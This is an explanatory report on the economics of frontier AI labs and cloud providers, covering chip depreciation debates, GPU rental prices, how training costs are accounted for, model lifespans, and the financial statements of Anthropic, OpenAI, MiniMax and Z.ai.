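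TechRadar reported the change at Alphabet, and Shaping Tomorrow's *AI's Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026) dates the changes at Microsoft and Oracle. Oracle's range is the one that *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) gives for the largest companies as a group. Microsoft's range is too wide for outsiders to tell which useful life it uses for its AI servers.

In 2022 Amazon raised the estimated useful life of its servers from four years to five, citing better hardware, software and data centre designs, and in 2024 it raised it to six. These changes cut depreciation by $3.6 billion and $3.2 billion in their first years. In 2025 it returned some equipment to five years because of an "increased pace of technology development", especially in AI. This added $217 million to depreciation in the first quarter of 2025 and about $510 million in the last, as Amazon bought more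 of the affected equipment. Amazon also retired some servers early, and Behind the Balance Sheet quotes its disclosure that this led to about $920 million in charges in the last quarter of 2024, with a further $0.6 billion expected in 2025.

After an assessment, Meta lengthened the useful lives of certain servers and network assets, which had been four to five years (Meta, 2025). Amazon shortened the useful lives of some of its own assets on the same day.

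Both companies could be right, because US and international rules define useful life as the period over which a particular owner expects to use the asset. Meta uses its chips for its own advertising and recommendations, while Amazon rents its chips to customers who can ask for newer ones. Cooper adds that a company planning to sell its equipment early should subtract the expected sale price before calculating depreciation. An owner who expects to sell a $50,000 chip for $25,000 after three years records $8,333 a year in depreciation, the same as one who expects to run it for six years and then scrap it.

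Cooper finds two features of the accounting rules more troubling than the choice of useful life. One is that changing the useful life affects only future charges. Suppose the owner of the $5 billion cluster starts with a four-year life and extends it to six after two years. The remaining $2.5 billion is then spread over four years, so the annual charge halves from $1.25 billion to $0.63 billion, lower than if the owner had chosen six years from the start. If the owner instead started with six years and cut the life to three after two years, the charge in the third year would be $3.33 billion.

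US rules, unlike international ones, do not require a company to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately. If $3 billion of a $5 billion cluster lasts four years and the rest lasts ten, separate charges total $0.95 billion a year for the first four years. A single charge based on the average life of 6.4 years is $0.78 billion a year. The average life is accurate, but using it understates the cost in the early years, when the company is also growing fastest.

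### Michael Burry's case for shorter lives

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the hyperscalers in November 2025 of inflating their profits. He wrote on X that understating depreciation in this way was "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", according to The Wealth Advisor's *‘Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Accuses AI Hyperscalers Of Artificially Boosting Earnings*. His post relied on how often Nvidia replaces its products, and other critics have added points about rents and wear. The combined argument has four steps:

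1. Nvidia brings out a much better chip every two or three years, and lately almost every year.
2. Customers then pay less to rent the older chips.
3. Chips that run day and night also wear out and fail.
4. A chip therefore keeps its value for two or three years, and a company that spreads its cost over five or six reports too little expense.

Michael Burry estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. He expected that by 2028 Oracle would be overstating its profits by 26.9 per cent and Meta by 20.8 per cent, according to The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*.

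Meta's accounts show that sums of this size are possible. Its servers and network assets had cost $98.0 billion by the end of 2025. Depreciating them over 5.5 years gives an annual charge of $17.8 billion, compared with $32.7 billion over three years. The real gap would be smaller, since some of those machines are already fully depreciated and many are ordinary servers. But it would grow, because Meta has been buying much more equipment each year.

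The main reply to the first step is that a new chip doesn't make an old one useless. Large training runs need tens of thousands of chips working in sync, and the newest chips and fastest networks matter most for them. Answering a user, known as inference, takes only a small group of chips, so older ones can move to it from training, analysts at SiliconANGLE argue. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that better software also keeps old hardware productive for longer, according to Rajgopal. Nvidia replied to Burry that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because that is how long they see them last, the National Law Review reports. Nvidia has an interest in saying this, since a shorter life would make its chips look more expensive.

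Moving old chips to inference works only while demand for inference grows fast enough to keep them busy and their sites have spare power. theCUBE Research, which makes the same argument as SiliconANGLE, still expects Nvidia's faster releases to shorten chips' lives from six years to five. Amazon's reversal fits that forecast and is evidence that Burry was right about the direction, but five years is still about twice what he thinks realistic.

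Evidence on wear is thin because cloud companies do not publish how often their AI chips fail permanently. Contract renewals are an indirect sign of how well chips last. Nvidia told analysts in November 2026 that customers were renewing multi-year contracts for its older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, at twice the original price, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026). Customers would be unlikely to commit to more years of a used chip if they expected it to break. However, these are Nvidia's own examples, and chips that failed earlier would not have come up for renewal.

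### What happened to rents in 2026

The H100, a four-year-old product, cost more to rent in October 2026 than a year earlier, contrary to Burry's second step, that rents on older chips fall. Epoch AI used a rate of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour for 2025. In mid-October 2026 the rate was $2.74 in an index of actual transactions, and the middle advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

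Newer chips had become more expensive too. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly prices for four Nvidia models by 17 to 21 per cent from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). Nvidia said in November that the rent on its B300, from the Blackwell generation, had risen more than 60 per cent since its release, and that cloud companies had no capacity to spare. An increase this large mostly reflects a shortage, although software can also make a chip more productive.

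Rents then began to fall. SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, gives late-November figures from Ornn, an index company that tracks the prices customers actually pay. The peaks in the table are calculated from the reported percentage falls.

| Chip | Peak | Rent at the peak | Rent in late November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 11 November | $7.77 | $6.53 | 16% |
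| B200 | 8 November | $9.95 | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| B300 | mid-October | $14.30 | $10.87 | 24% |

Price levels from different indices are hard to compare. Ornn's price for the H200, which is an H100 with more memory, is more than double the October transaction price for the H100. Changes within one index are a better guide to price trends.

SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut the rent it charges for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, in line with what SpaceX's largest customers pay. Small customers had been paying extra because chips were scarce, and that premium had largely gone. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus among sellers. Parekh thinks that new US limits on Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres may free up more chips.

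Elon Musk disputed that SpaceX's rental prices were falling overall. He said that groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, but that tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive and the average price was rising, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). SpaceX rents out the chips, so Musk has an interest in the claim, but some prices did recover. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that, on another measure, the B200 rose 4.7 per cent to $9.52 in the week to 28 November, while the B300 fell 5.7 per cent.

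Even the lower rents are high compared with the cost of the chips. SpaceX is offering H200s from early 2027 at about $5 an hour. At 80 per cent use, a chip would earn $35,000 a year. If it cost $50,000, including its share of the cluster, it would pay for itself in about 17 months, before running costs. If the rent then fell by 28 per cent a year, it would cover electricity and six-year depreciation, together about $1.29 an hour, for roughly four years. By then, an H200 bought in 2024 would be more than six years old. If a surplus first halved the rent to $2.50, it would cover those costs for only about two years, and a six-year depreciation period would be too long.

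Prices in 2026 therefore contradict the claim that chips become nearly worthless after two or three years, but they don't prove that a six-year useful life is right. A shortage raises the rent on all chips, including old ones, and most chips bought in this boom are less than three years old.

Resale prices would measure a chip's value more directly than rents do, but Rajgopal warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and its prices swing with shortages and gluts. A chip's resale price reflects all the rent it is expected to earn, not just the current period's, so it can drop sharply when buyers merely expect a surplus.

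### Who loses when chips lose value

A lab that owns its chips bears the whole loss when they fall in value. If it rents them, it does not assign them a useful life in its accounts, and who bears the risk of that loss depends on the length of the contract.

With a short contract, the risk stays with the cloud company. SpaceX bears this risk because Anthropic can leave their agreements from early 2027. Anthropic's executives told analysts in November that the agreements would not continue past the middle of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), but Musk says that Anthropic is very likely to rent much more. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic will not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, so SpaceX is looking for a new tenant at $5 an hour per chip. At Ornn's price of $6.53, the cluster would earn about $670 million more a year if it were always in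 use. SpaceX also rents to Google for $920 million a month under an agreement that runs to June 2029.

A lab that rents chips on a long contract at a fixed price takes the risk that market rents will fall. Suppose it rents 100,000 chips for five years at $2.50 an hour each and the market rent falls by 28 per cent a year. By the third year a rival can rent the same chips for $1.30, and the lab is paying about $1 billion a year more than the market price. This reduces the lab's profit, while the cloud company's depreciation still looks sound. Anthropic's five-year leases of Broadcom-designed chips work broadly like this. The investors who own those chips depend on resale prices only if Anthropic stops paying.

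Cloud companies differ in how much of this risk they can absorb. Amazon or Alphabet can offset a loss on old chips with profits from shopping or advertising. CoreWeave does little except rent out computing, so a drop in rental prices when its contracts end would affect its whole business.

Short contracts cost Anthropic more during the shortage. If the surplus of late November lasts, Anthropic can return SpaceX's chips in 2027, but it will still owe rent on its long leases.

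## How the cost of a trained model is spread over time

A lab's balance sheet normally lists the chips it owns but not the models it has trained. People still talk about "amortising" training costs, and they can mean either of two things.

In accounting, amortising a cost means recording it as an asset (capitalising it) and then charging part of it against each period's income, much as a company depreciates chips. A company can do this only where the accounting rules treat the cost as an asset. Economists also use the word for a calculation that anyone can do, whatever the company's books show. They divide the cost of developing a model by the months it stays on sale, or by the tokens it generates, to find how much each month or token must contribute. The answer depends heavily on the model's commercial life, which is the time from release until customers move to a successor or a rival.

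### What US rules require

US accounting rules require companies to record research and development costs as expenses in the period they incur them and to disclose the total. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) adopted this requirement, now in ASC 730, in 1974. It reasoned that the benefits of research are too uncertain when a company pays for it, and that studies had found little relation between research spending and later profits. The rule makes no exception for projects that succeed, so a company expenses the final training run of a profitable model in the same way as a failed experiment.

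A company does, however, record research equipment as an asset if it could also use the equipment for something else, as it can with AI chips. The depreciation counts as a research cost while researchers are using the equipment. In the earlier example of a $5 billion cluster with a four-year life, a 90-day training run adds $308 million of depreciation to research expense. When the cluster switches to answering customers, its depreciation becomes a cost of serving them. A lab that owns its chips therefore spreads the cost of the machines over time but not the cost of the model, because it has charged the whole $308 million by the time the run ends.

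Software has its own rules, and they could in principle lead to a different result. Labs sell most of their models as an online service, so the customer never receives a copy. FASB generally counts software sold this way as internal-use software, under ASC 350-40. Deloitte explains that the current version requires companies to capitalise development costs once the "preliminary project stage" is complete. A lab could argue that its experiments are the preliminary stage and the final run is development. But ASC 350-40 also sends software that belongs to a particular research project back to ASC 730, and until its release a frontier model looks a lot like a research project. (ASC 350-40 does say that companies must expense "training costs", but it means the cost of teaching staff to use the software.)

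Anthropic appears to expense its training costs as it incurs them rather than capitalise them. In the first half of 2025 it reported $2.334 billion of compute and infrastructure expense on revenue of $1.163 billion, according to EconoTimes. Leaked projections for 2025 put its gross margin at 40 per cent, which would make the cost of serving customers about $0.7 billion. Most of the other $1.6 billion was presumably research compute, which the company charged to the half-year in which it used the chips.

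Labs can use a different method in figures they prepare for private investors. In documents it showed investors in 2024, OpenAI spread part of its research compute costs over several years. While research spending is rising, this makes the current year's loss look smaller than if the company expensed those costs immediately.

FASB has since rewritten the software rules in ASU 2025-06. The update removes the project stages because, as Deloitte reports, the board observed that companies don't always develop software in a linear order. Under the new test, a company starts capitalising costs once management has committed the money and the project will probably be completed and work as intended. A project doesn't meet that test while the software has novel or unproven features that testing has not yet resolved, or while the company is still substantially revising what the software must do. Both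 conditions apply to a frontier model during training, because a lab learns what the model can do mostly by training it.

The update will therefore probably confirm the practice of expensing. According to KPMG's *FASB issues final ASU on software cost accounting* (2026), it is meant to bring the accounting for software sold as a service closer to that for licensed software, for which companies have usually capitalised little. Schneider Downs says it applies to financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, so companies that report by calendar year must adopt it by 2028. EY (2025) notes that companies may adopt it early and choose whether to restate past years, so two labs could follow different software rules before 2028.

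### What international rules allow

MiniMax reports under international rules, where the standard for intangible assets is IAS 38. It divides a project into a research phase, which the company must expense, and a development phase. The company capitalises development costs from the point at which it can show that:

- finishing the asset is technically feasible
- it intends to finish the asset and to use or sell it
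- it is able to use or sell it
- the asset will probably earn money, and how
- it has the resources to finish
- it can measure the cost reliably

If a company can't separate the research phase from the development phase, it must treat all the spending as research. Companies must capitalise development costs once all the conditions are met, but they judge for themselves when that happens, so in practice they have a good deal of choice.

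MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that the company capitalised no internal development costs in 2025. Its research and development expense rose 34 per cent, from $189.0 million in 2024 to $252.8 million. The report also warns investors that the company's research spending "may not generate the results we expect to achieve". That warning would be awkward if the company had capitalised the spending, because it would then have had to show that the resulting asset would probably earn money.

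Capitalising training costs would not have changed MiniMax's results much. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs, the part of research compute most likely to qualify as development, took 22.6 per cent of the $141 million MiniMax spent on it in the year to September 2025, or about $32 million. If MiniMax had capitalised all $32 million, spent evenly over the year, and amortised each run over the following 12 months, about half would still have been on the balance sheet at the end of the year. The loss would have been about $16 million smaller, a difference equal to 6 per cent of the research expense. In later years, the amortisation of older models would have offset part of this reduction.

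Z.ai seems to expense its training too. Its prospectus includes $183 million of research compute in spending for the first half of 2025, nearly seven times its revenue for the period.

Under both sets of rules, a company that buys an AI lab records the lab's technology at its estimated market value and amortises it. A model that is not on its developer's balance sheet could therefore become an asset worth billions when another company buys the lab.

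### Why fast growth looks like failure

A hypothetical lab develops one model a year and sells it only during the following year. Each model costs three times as much to develop as the last. After the cost of serving customers, each brings in one and a half times its development cost, so every model makes money. The lab stops developing new models after the third.

| Year | Development cost, $bn | Earned from last year's model, $bn | Profit if the lab expenses development, $bn | Profit if it amortises development over the year of sales, $bn |
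|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | −4.5 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 13.5 | +13.5 | +4.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods give a total profit of $6.5 billion over the five years, and the cash flows are identical. If the lab expenses development, its losses grow as long as it grows, and its most profitable year comes when it stops developing models. If it had developed a fourth model for $27 billion, year 4 would have shown its largest loss, $13.5 billion, instead of its largest profit, even with the same customers paying the same prices. Because it stopped, it has nothing left to sell in year 5.

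A lab can report a profit after it stops training new models even if its models never earned back their cost. If each model earned back only 80 per cent of its cost, the lab would still report a profit of $7.2 billion in year 4, but it would lose $2.6 billion over the five years.

The effect depends on how fast development spending grows compared with revenue. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 per cent of it a year later, because revenue grew fourteenfold while the expense grew 3.8-fold. Its accounts improved while it was growing fastest, which couldn't have happened if it had spent several times each gain on the next model, as the invented lab did.

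A real lab would also save less by stopping training than the table suggests. Its own chips would keep depreciating, and it would still owe rent on the chips it leases. Anthropic's commitments total $69.8 billion for the 12 months from October 2026, while its compute spending, according to You, was running at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter. If Anthropic stopped training, it would have to find customers for the spare capacity or pay for idle chips. Kahn warns that these commitments could put heavy pressure on its margins even if customer demand only slows.

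### Spreading $3 billion over 6, 12 and 18 months

Suppose a lab spends $3 billion developing a model, including experiments, failed runs and staff. The table shows what the model must contribute each month to recover that cost over three possible commercial lives. The comparison with revenue uses $2.7 billion a month, Anthropic's average in the first half of 2026. The last column assumes the model generates 100 trillion tokens a month.

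| Commercial life | Needed per month | Share of $2.7bn monthly revenue | Needed per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $500m | 18% | $5.00 |
| 12 months | $250m | 9% | $2.50 |
| 18 months | $167m | 6% | $1.67 |

A lab with revenue of $500 million a month would need all of it to repay a $3 billion model in six months, but only a third of it to repay the model over 18 months. A large lab can therefore survive a model's short commercial life when the same short life would ruin a small lab.

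A lab has to recover these sums from the revenue left after the cost of serving customers. At a gross margin of 40 per cent, recovering $3 billion of development costs takes $7.5 billion of sales, or $1.25 billion a month over six months and $417 million a month over 18. If a lab capitalised the $3 billion and amortised it over 12 months, it would normally include the charge in the cost of revenue. On revenue of $2.7 billion a month, that would lower its reported gross margin, the measure of profitability that investors often examine first, by 9 percentage points.

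Equal monthly contributions are also unrealistic, because a model usually earns less once newer ones appear. If the contribution halves every six months and the lab wants to recover its $3 billion within a year, the model must contribute $436 million in its first month and $122 million in its twelfth. Two-thirds of the total must come in the first six months, so a rival's release three months after launch does much more damage than one nine months after.

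If the lab overestimates the model's useful life, it has to record the remaining loss all at once. Suppose it capitalises the $3 billion and plans to amortise it over 18 months, but a rival makes the model obsolete after six. The lab has charged only $1 billion and must immediately write off most or all of the other $2 billion. Expensing avoids this risk, which is a fair argument for the US rule in an industry that replaces its products so quickly.

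### How long models keep their customers

Labs publish release and retirement dates, which set an outer limit on a model's commercial life.

| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Time on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, in ChatGPT | March 2023 | April 2025 | 25 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |
| GPT-4o, in ChatGPT | May 2024 | February 2026 | 21 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 months |
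| GPT-4.5, for developers | February 2025 | July 2025 | under 5 months |

Most customers stop using a model long before it is retired. When OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure somewhat overstates the loss of interest, since by then only paying subscribers could select the model. OpenAI had first removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back within days because so many subscribers complained.

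GPT-4.5 had the shortest life in the table and probably the most expensive final run. OpenAI withdrew it from developers because the newer GPT-4.1 performed about as well on many tasks at a much lower price. Epoch AI estimates that the final run cost about $390 million, which works out to $87 million for each month that developers could use the model. If GPT-4.5 had lasted as long as GPT-4o, the monthly figure would have been $19 million. Both monthly figures are rough, because some ChatGPT subscribers kept access for longer and OpenAI may also have used the model to develop others.

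The gaps between releases have shortened too. OpenAI took 14 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, nine more to reach GPT-4.5 and less than six to reach GPT-5. Anthropic now releases models at a similar pace. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note to investors written before the public filing, reported that Claude Opus 4.8 led independent tests on a set of coding problems. By late October Mowshowitz was already discussing its successor, Opus 5, and wrote that people had disliked both.

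PitchBook puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months, but argues that switching costs last longer. Its main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which has $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue. Companies have built the tool into the systems that test and release their software, so they may keep using it when Anthropic changes the underlying model. On this view, a lab keeps its customers long after it loses its lead, possibly through several models. The half-life is an analyst's rule of thumb and describes test scores, not sales.

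Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 are a partial test. Mowshowitz estimates that revenue grew 45 per cent to $16.8 billion, slightly below the figure the company later gave. Together with the half-year total, this implies revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, a rise of close to 150 per cent. He attributes the slowdown mainly to weaker models relative to OpenAI's and customers' concerns about data retention, and mentions claims that demand dips in the summer. Revenue still rose by more than $5 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic evidently won less new business because it fell behind for a few months, but there is no sign that existing customers left in large numbers.

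Consumer products may depend more on new models. Dolphin Research, which analyses listed companies, blames slower sales of MiniMax's consumer apps in late 2025 on the lack of a major new base model that quarter. This is an inference, as MiniMax's annual report gave no user numbers for the apps. In February 2026, when MiniMax released M2.5, daily token use of its M2 text models was about six times the December level. That figure doesn't measure revenue, and because it covers the whole M2 series, it doesn't show how quickly customers dropped the older versions.

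### When one model becomes the next

A lab can stop selling a model and still use its parameters, because labs often build a new version by training an old one further. DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case. DeepSeek released it in December 2024 and replaced it with an updated version three months later, but it also used the same base model to build R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of training R1 at $294,000, about 5 per cent of V3's $5.6 million. In August 2025 it trained the base model on about 840 billion more tokens to make V3.1, and in December it built V3.2 from V3.1. DeepSeek was still earning money from V3's parameters a year after releasing the model.

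For such a family, the base model and each version need separate useful lives. Suppose the lab in the earlier example spent $2 billion of its $3 billion on the base model and $1 billion on turning it into the first product. It then spends $500 million on each of two later versions, and each of the three versions sells for six months.

| What the products must contribute per month | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 |
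|---|---|---|---|
| First version repays the whole base model | $500m | $83m | $83m |
| All three versions share the base model | $278m | $194m | $194m |

The total is $4 billion either way. In the first row, the original product looks like a poor investment and its successors look extremely cheap. The second row is a better guide to whether the family pays for itself, but the lab can calculate it only if it knows how long the base model will stay in use. If a rival's release forced the lab to start again from a new base after six months, the first version would have to earn back the full $500 million a month after all. Outsiders can tell which DeepSeek models share a base because the company publishes this information, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely disclose about their own models.

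## What the companies' accounts show and leave out

The labs' financial results come from sources of uneven quality. Anthropic and the two listed Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, put theirs in documents for investors, and can be sued if those documents are misleading. An auditor checked OpenAI's 2025 accounts, but the public knows them only through a leak, and its 2026 figures come from press reports of what it told investors. Google, Meta and SpaceX publish full accounts in which model development is one cost among many.

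| Company and period | Revenue, $bn | Operating result, $bn | Where the figures come from | Audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.59 | −8.06 | S-1 | Yes |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | 33.24 | −1.26 | Amended S-1 | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.07 | −20.92 | Leaked accounts | Yes |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | 10.0 | −10.9, before pay in shares | Press reports of figures for investors | No |
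| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 0.05 | −0.26 | Prospectus | Yes |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 0.03 | −0.29 | Prospectus | Yes |

### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, almost five months after the company sent a confidential draft to the US securities regulator. The first version covered results to the end of June, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that the 2026 results, unlike the annual accounts, are unaudited. US auditors must name the matters they found hardest to judge, but Cape Fear Advisors explain that this rule applies only from a company's first annual report after listing, which for Anthropic will be its report on 2026.

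The regulator cleared the final version on 18 November. Anthropic closed the offering two days later, and the banks used their full option to buy extra shares (Anthropic, 2026). That raised the company's proceeds from $79.4 billion to about $91.6 billion before fees, not counting a private placement that closed at the same time.

The table shows Anthropic's operating results in billions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from a Reuters report on the draft filing, relayed in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Most of the 2026 figures come from Sacra. The second half of 2025 is the full year minus the first half. The split of compute between the first two quarters of 2026 follows from the half-year total and the 64 per cent rise that Strauss and O'Reilly report.

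| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.16 | 2.33 | −2.14 |
| Second half of 2025 | 3.42 | 5.00 | −5.92 |
| **Whole of 2025** | **4.59** | **7.33** | **−8.06** |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | −1.67 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | +0.97 |
| **First half of 2026** | **16.29** | **8.95** | **−0.69** |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | −0.57 |
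| **January to September 2026** | **33.24** | **18.81** | **−1.26** |

Anthropic's revenue was only $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, when it had an operating loss of $2.98 billion, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

Anthropic tracks a ratio it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by compute and infrastructure expense. It was 0.5 in the first half of 2025, 0.69 in the last quarter of that year, 1.4 in the first quarter of 2026, 2.08 in the second and 1.72 in the third. The ratio moves this much because Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so most of its compute bill for the next few months is already fixed. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that must pay for its leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full. In the second quarter of 2026,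 revenue rose 144 per cent, much faster than compute expense, and Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit.

Anthropic's operating expenses rose by more than its revenue in the third quarter, when it had to buy extra capacity at short notice. Expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Compute accounts for $4.3 billion of that $6.9 billion increase, and a programme in which the company matches its employees' charitable donations with its own shares accounts for up to $2.0 billion more. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, after price cuts and contract discounts that cost about $600 million. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

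### From $16.3 billion of revenue to a net loss of $80.7 billion

Anthropic's headline results for the first half of 2026 were an operating loss of $693 million, an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion, all starting from the same revenue. The cost lines below come from Franzen (2026), *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, except for the two rows marked with an asterisk, which are calculated as the remainder after the others.

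| Step | Amount, $bn | Result so far, $bn |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +16.29 | 16.29 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −8.95 | 7.34 |
| Staff | −3.15 | 4.19 |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | −3.17 | 1.02 |
| All other running costs* | −1.71 | **−0.69, operating loss** |
| Revaluation of convertible notes and similar contracts | −72.39 | −73.08 |
| Other non-cash charges on financial instruments | −8.72 | −81.80 |
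| Interest earned and everything else* | +1.05 | **−80.75, net loss** |

To calculate its adjusted profit, Anthropic starts with its operating loss of $0.69 billion and adds back the cost of paying staff in shares and of non-cash charitable contributions. These came to about $2.3 billion, giving an adjusted profit of $1.62 billion, or 10 per cent of revenue.

The adjusted figure is a fair guide to whether sales cover the bills Anthropic pays in cash. But issuing shares to staff is still a real cost, because the company would otherwise have to offer them more cash to stay, and existing shareholders bear that cost by owning a smaller part of the company. The items added back also recur. The company's adjusted margins imply that it added back about $1.1 billion in the first quarter, $1.2 billion in the second and $3.1 billion in the third, when the donation programme was unusually large. Its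 adjusted profit therefore rose slightly in the third quarter, to about $2.5 billion, while its operating result fell by $1.5 billion.

The difference between operating loss and net loss comes almost entirely from items unrelated to selling AI, such as changes in the value of convertible notes. Suppose a lab borrows $1 billion by issuing a note that converts into 100 million shares, worth $10 each at the time. If investors later value the shares at $50, the lab owes shares worth $5 billion. Under the method Anthropic uses, the lab records the extra $4 billion as a loss, though it pays nothing. If the share price then fell to $30, the lab would record a $2 billion gain and look more profitable because its shares had lost value.

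Anthropic's valuation went from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in late May, so the charge for that half-year was enormous.

| Period | Operating result, $bn | Revaluation charge, $bn | Net result, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −8.06 | about 34 | −41.97 |
| First half of 2026 | −0.69 | 72.4 | −80.75 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | −0.57 | 21.9 | −23.29 |
| January to September 2026 | −1.26 | 94.3 | −104.04 |

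Some of Anthropic's investors recorded gains from the same rise in its value. Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mainly on its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic's charges should shrink now that it has listed and most of its notes can convert into shares, but they may not disappear, because Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of unconverted notes.

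Interest is the only item below the operating line that brings in cash. Anthropic earned $2.4 billion on its cash and investments in the first nine months of 2026, more than its operating loss of $1.26 billion. This income is earned on money from shareholders, so it will fall as Anthropic spends that money.

Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half, compared with an outflow of $1.5 billion a year earlier. Anthropic attributed part of the improvement to when customers paid it and when it paid its suppliers. A company that pays a bill in July instead of June, for example, has more cash on 30 June but is no better off.

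Anthropic's future operating results will also not be fully comparable with earlier ones, because the company is moving from renting computing to leasing chips. If it accounts for the five-year, $125.2 billion chip lease as a finance lease, it will record the interest below the operating result, not as an operating cost. At 6 per cent on an average debt of about $63 billion, Anthropic would still have to pay nearly $4 billion a year in interest.

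### The Chinese prospectuses

The American accounts don't make clear how compute costs divide between research and inference. MiniMax and Z.ai, though tiny next to Anthropic, reported the two separately in their prospectuses. Hong Kong also requires a prospectus to include an accountants' report on the figures, so these prospectuses are the best evidence available on the split.

In 2025 MiniMax spent almost four times as much on research compute as on inference, and Z.ai about twenty times as much. Labs with few customers spend little on serving them, so these ratios don't show how a larger lab divides its spending. Both should fall as sales grow.

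### OpenAI's leaked accounts

OpenAI has never published its accounts. In June 2026 Ed Zitron, who writes Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, obtained audited documents for 2024 and 2025, which the Financial Times independently verified. Most other articles about OpenAI's 2025 results derive from his report, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

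In 2024 OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion and costs of $12.4 billion. In 2025 revenue rose to $13.07 billion and costs to $34 billion, leaving an operating loss of $20.92 billion. That year OpenAI lost $1.60 for each dollar of revenue, slightly less than Anthropic's $1.76.

Tolomia (2026) reports in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development, more than half of all its costs, and $5.73 billion on sales and marketing. That leaves about $9.1 billion for serving customers and general administration. The research and development figure includes salaries and share-based pay as well as computing, so it doesn't measure research compute alone. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, which would be just under half of that figure.

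Reports differ on OpenAI's net loss. Zitron and Tolomia put it at $38.5 billion, while Cape Fear Advisors, working from the same leak, give $60.4 billion. OpenAI took a charge of $41.55 billion related to its conversion from a non-profit to a for-profit company. Adding that to the operating loss gives $62.5 billion, which is close to the higher figure. The lower figure is probably only the part of the loss that belongs to OpenAI's own shareholders. Zitron described the 2024 loss of $5.09 billion as "attributable to the company", and it too was smaller than that year's operating loss of $8.7 billion. If so, the other $21.9 billion fell on outside investors who held stakes in businesses within the group.

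The 2026 figures are weaker evidence. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the revenue figure to a person familiar with what OpenAI told investors. Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) and 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) summarise investor documents that The Wall Street Journal saw.

| OpenAI, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
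|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $6.7bn | $10.0bn |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1bn | $10.9bn |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

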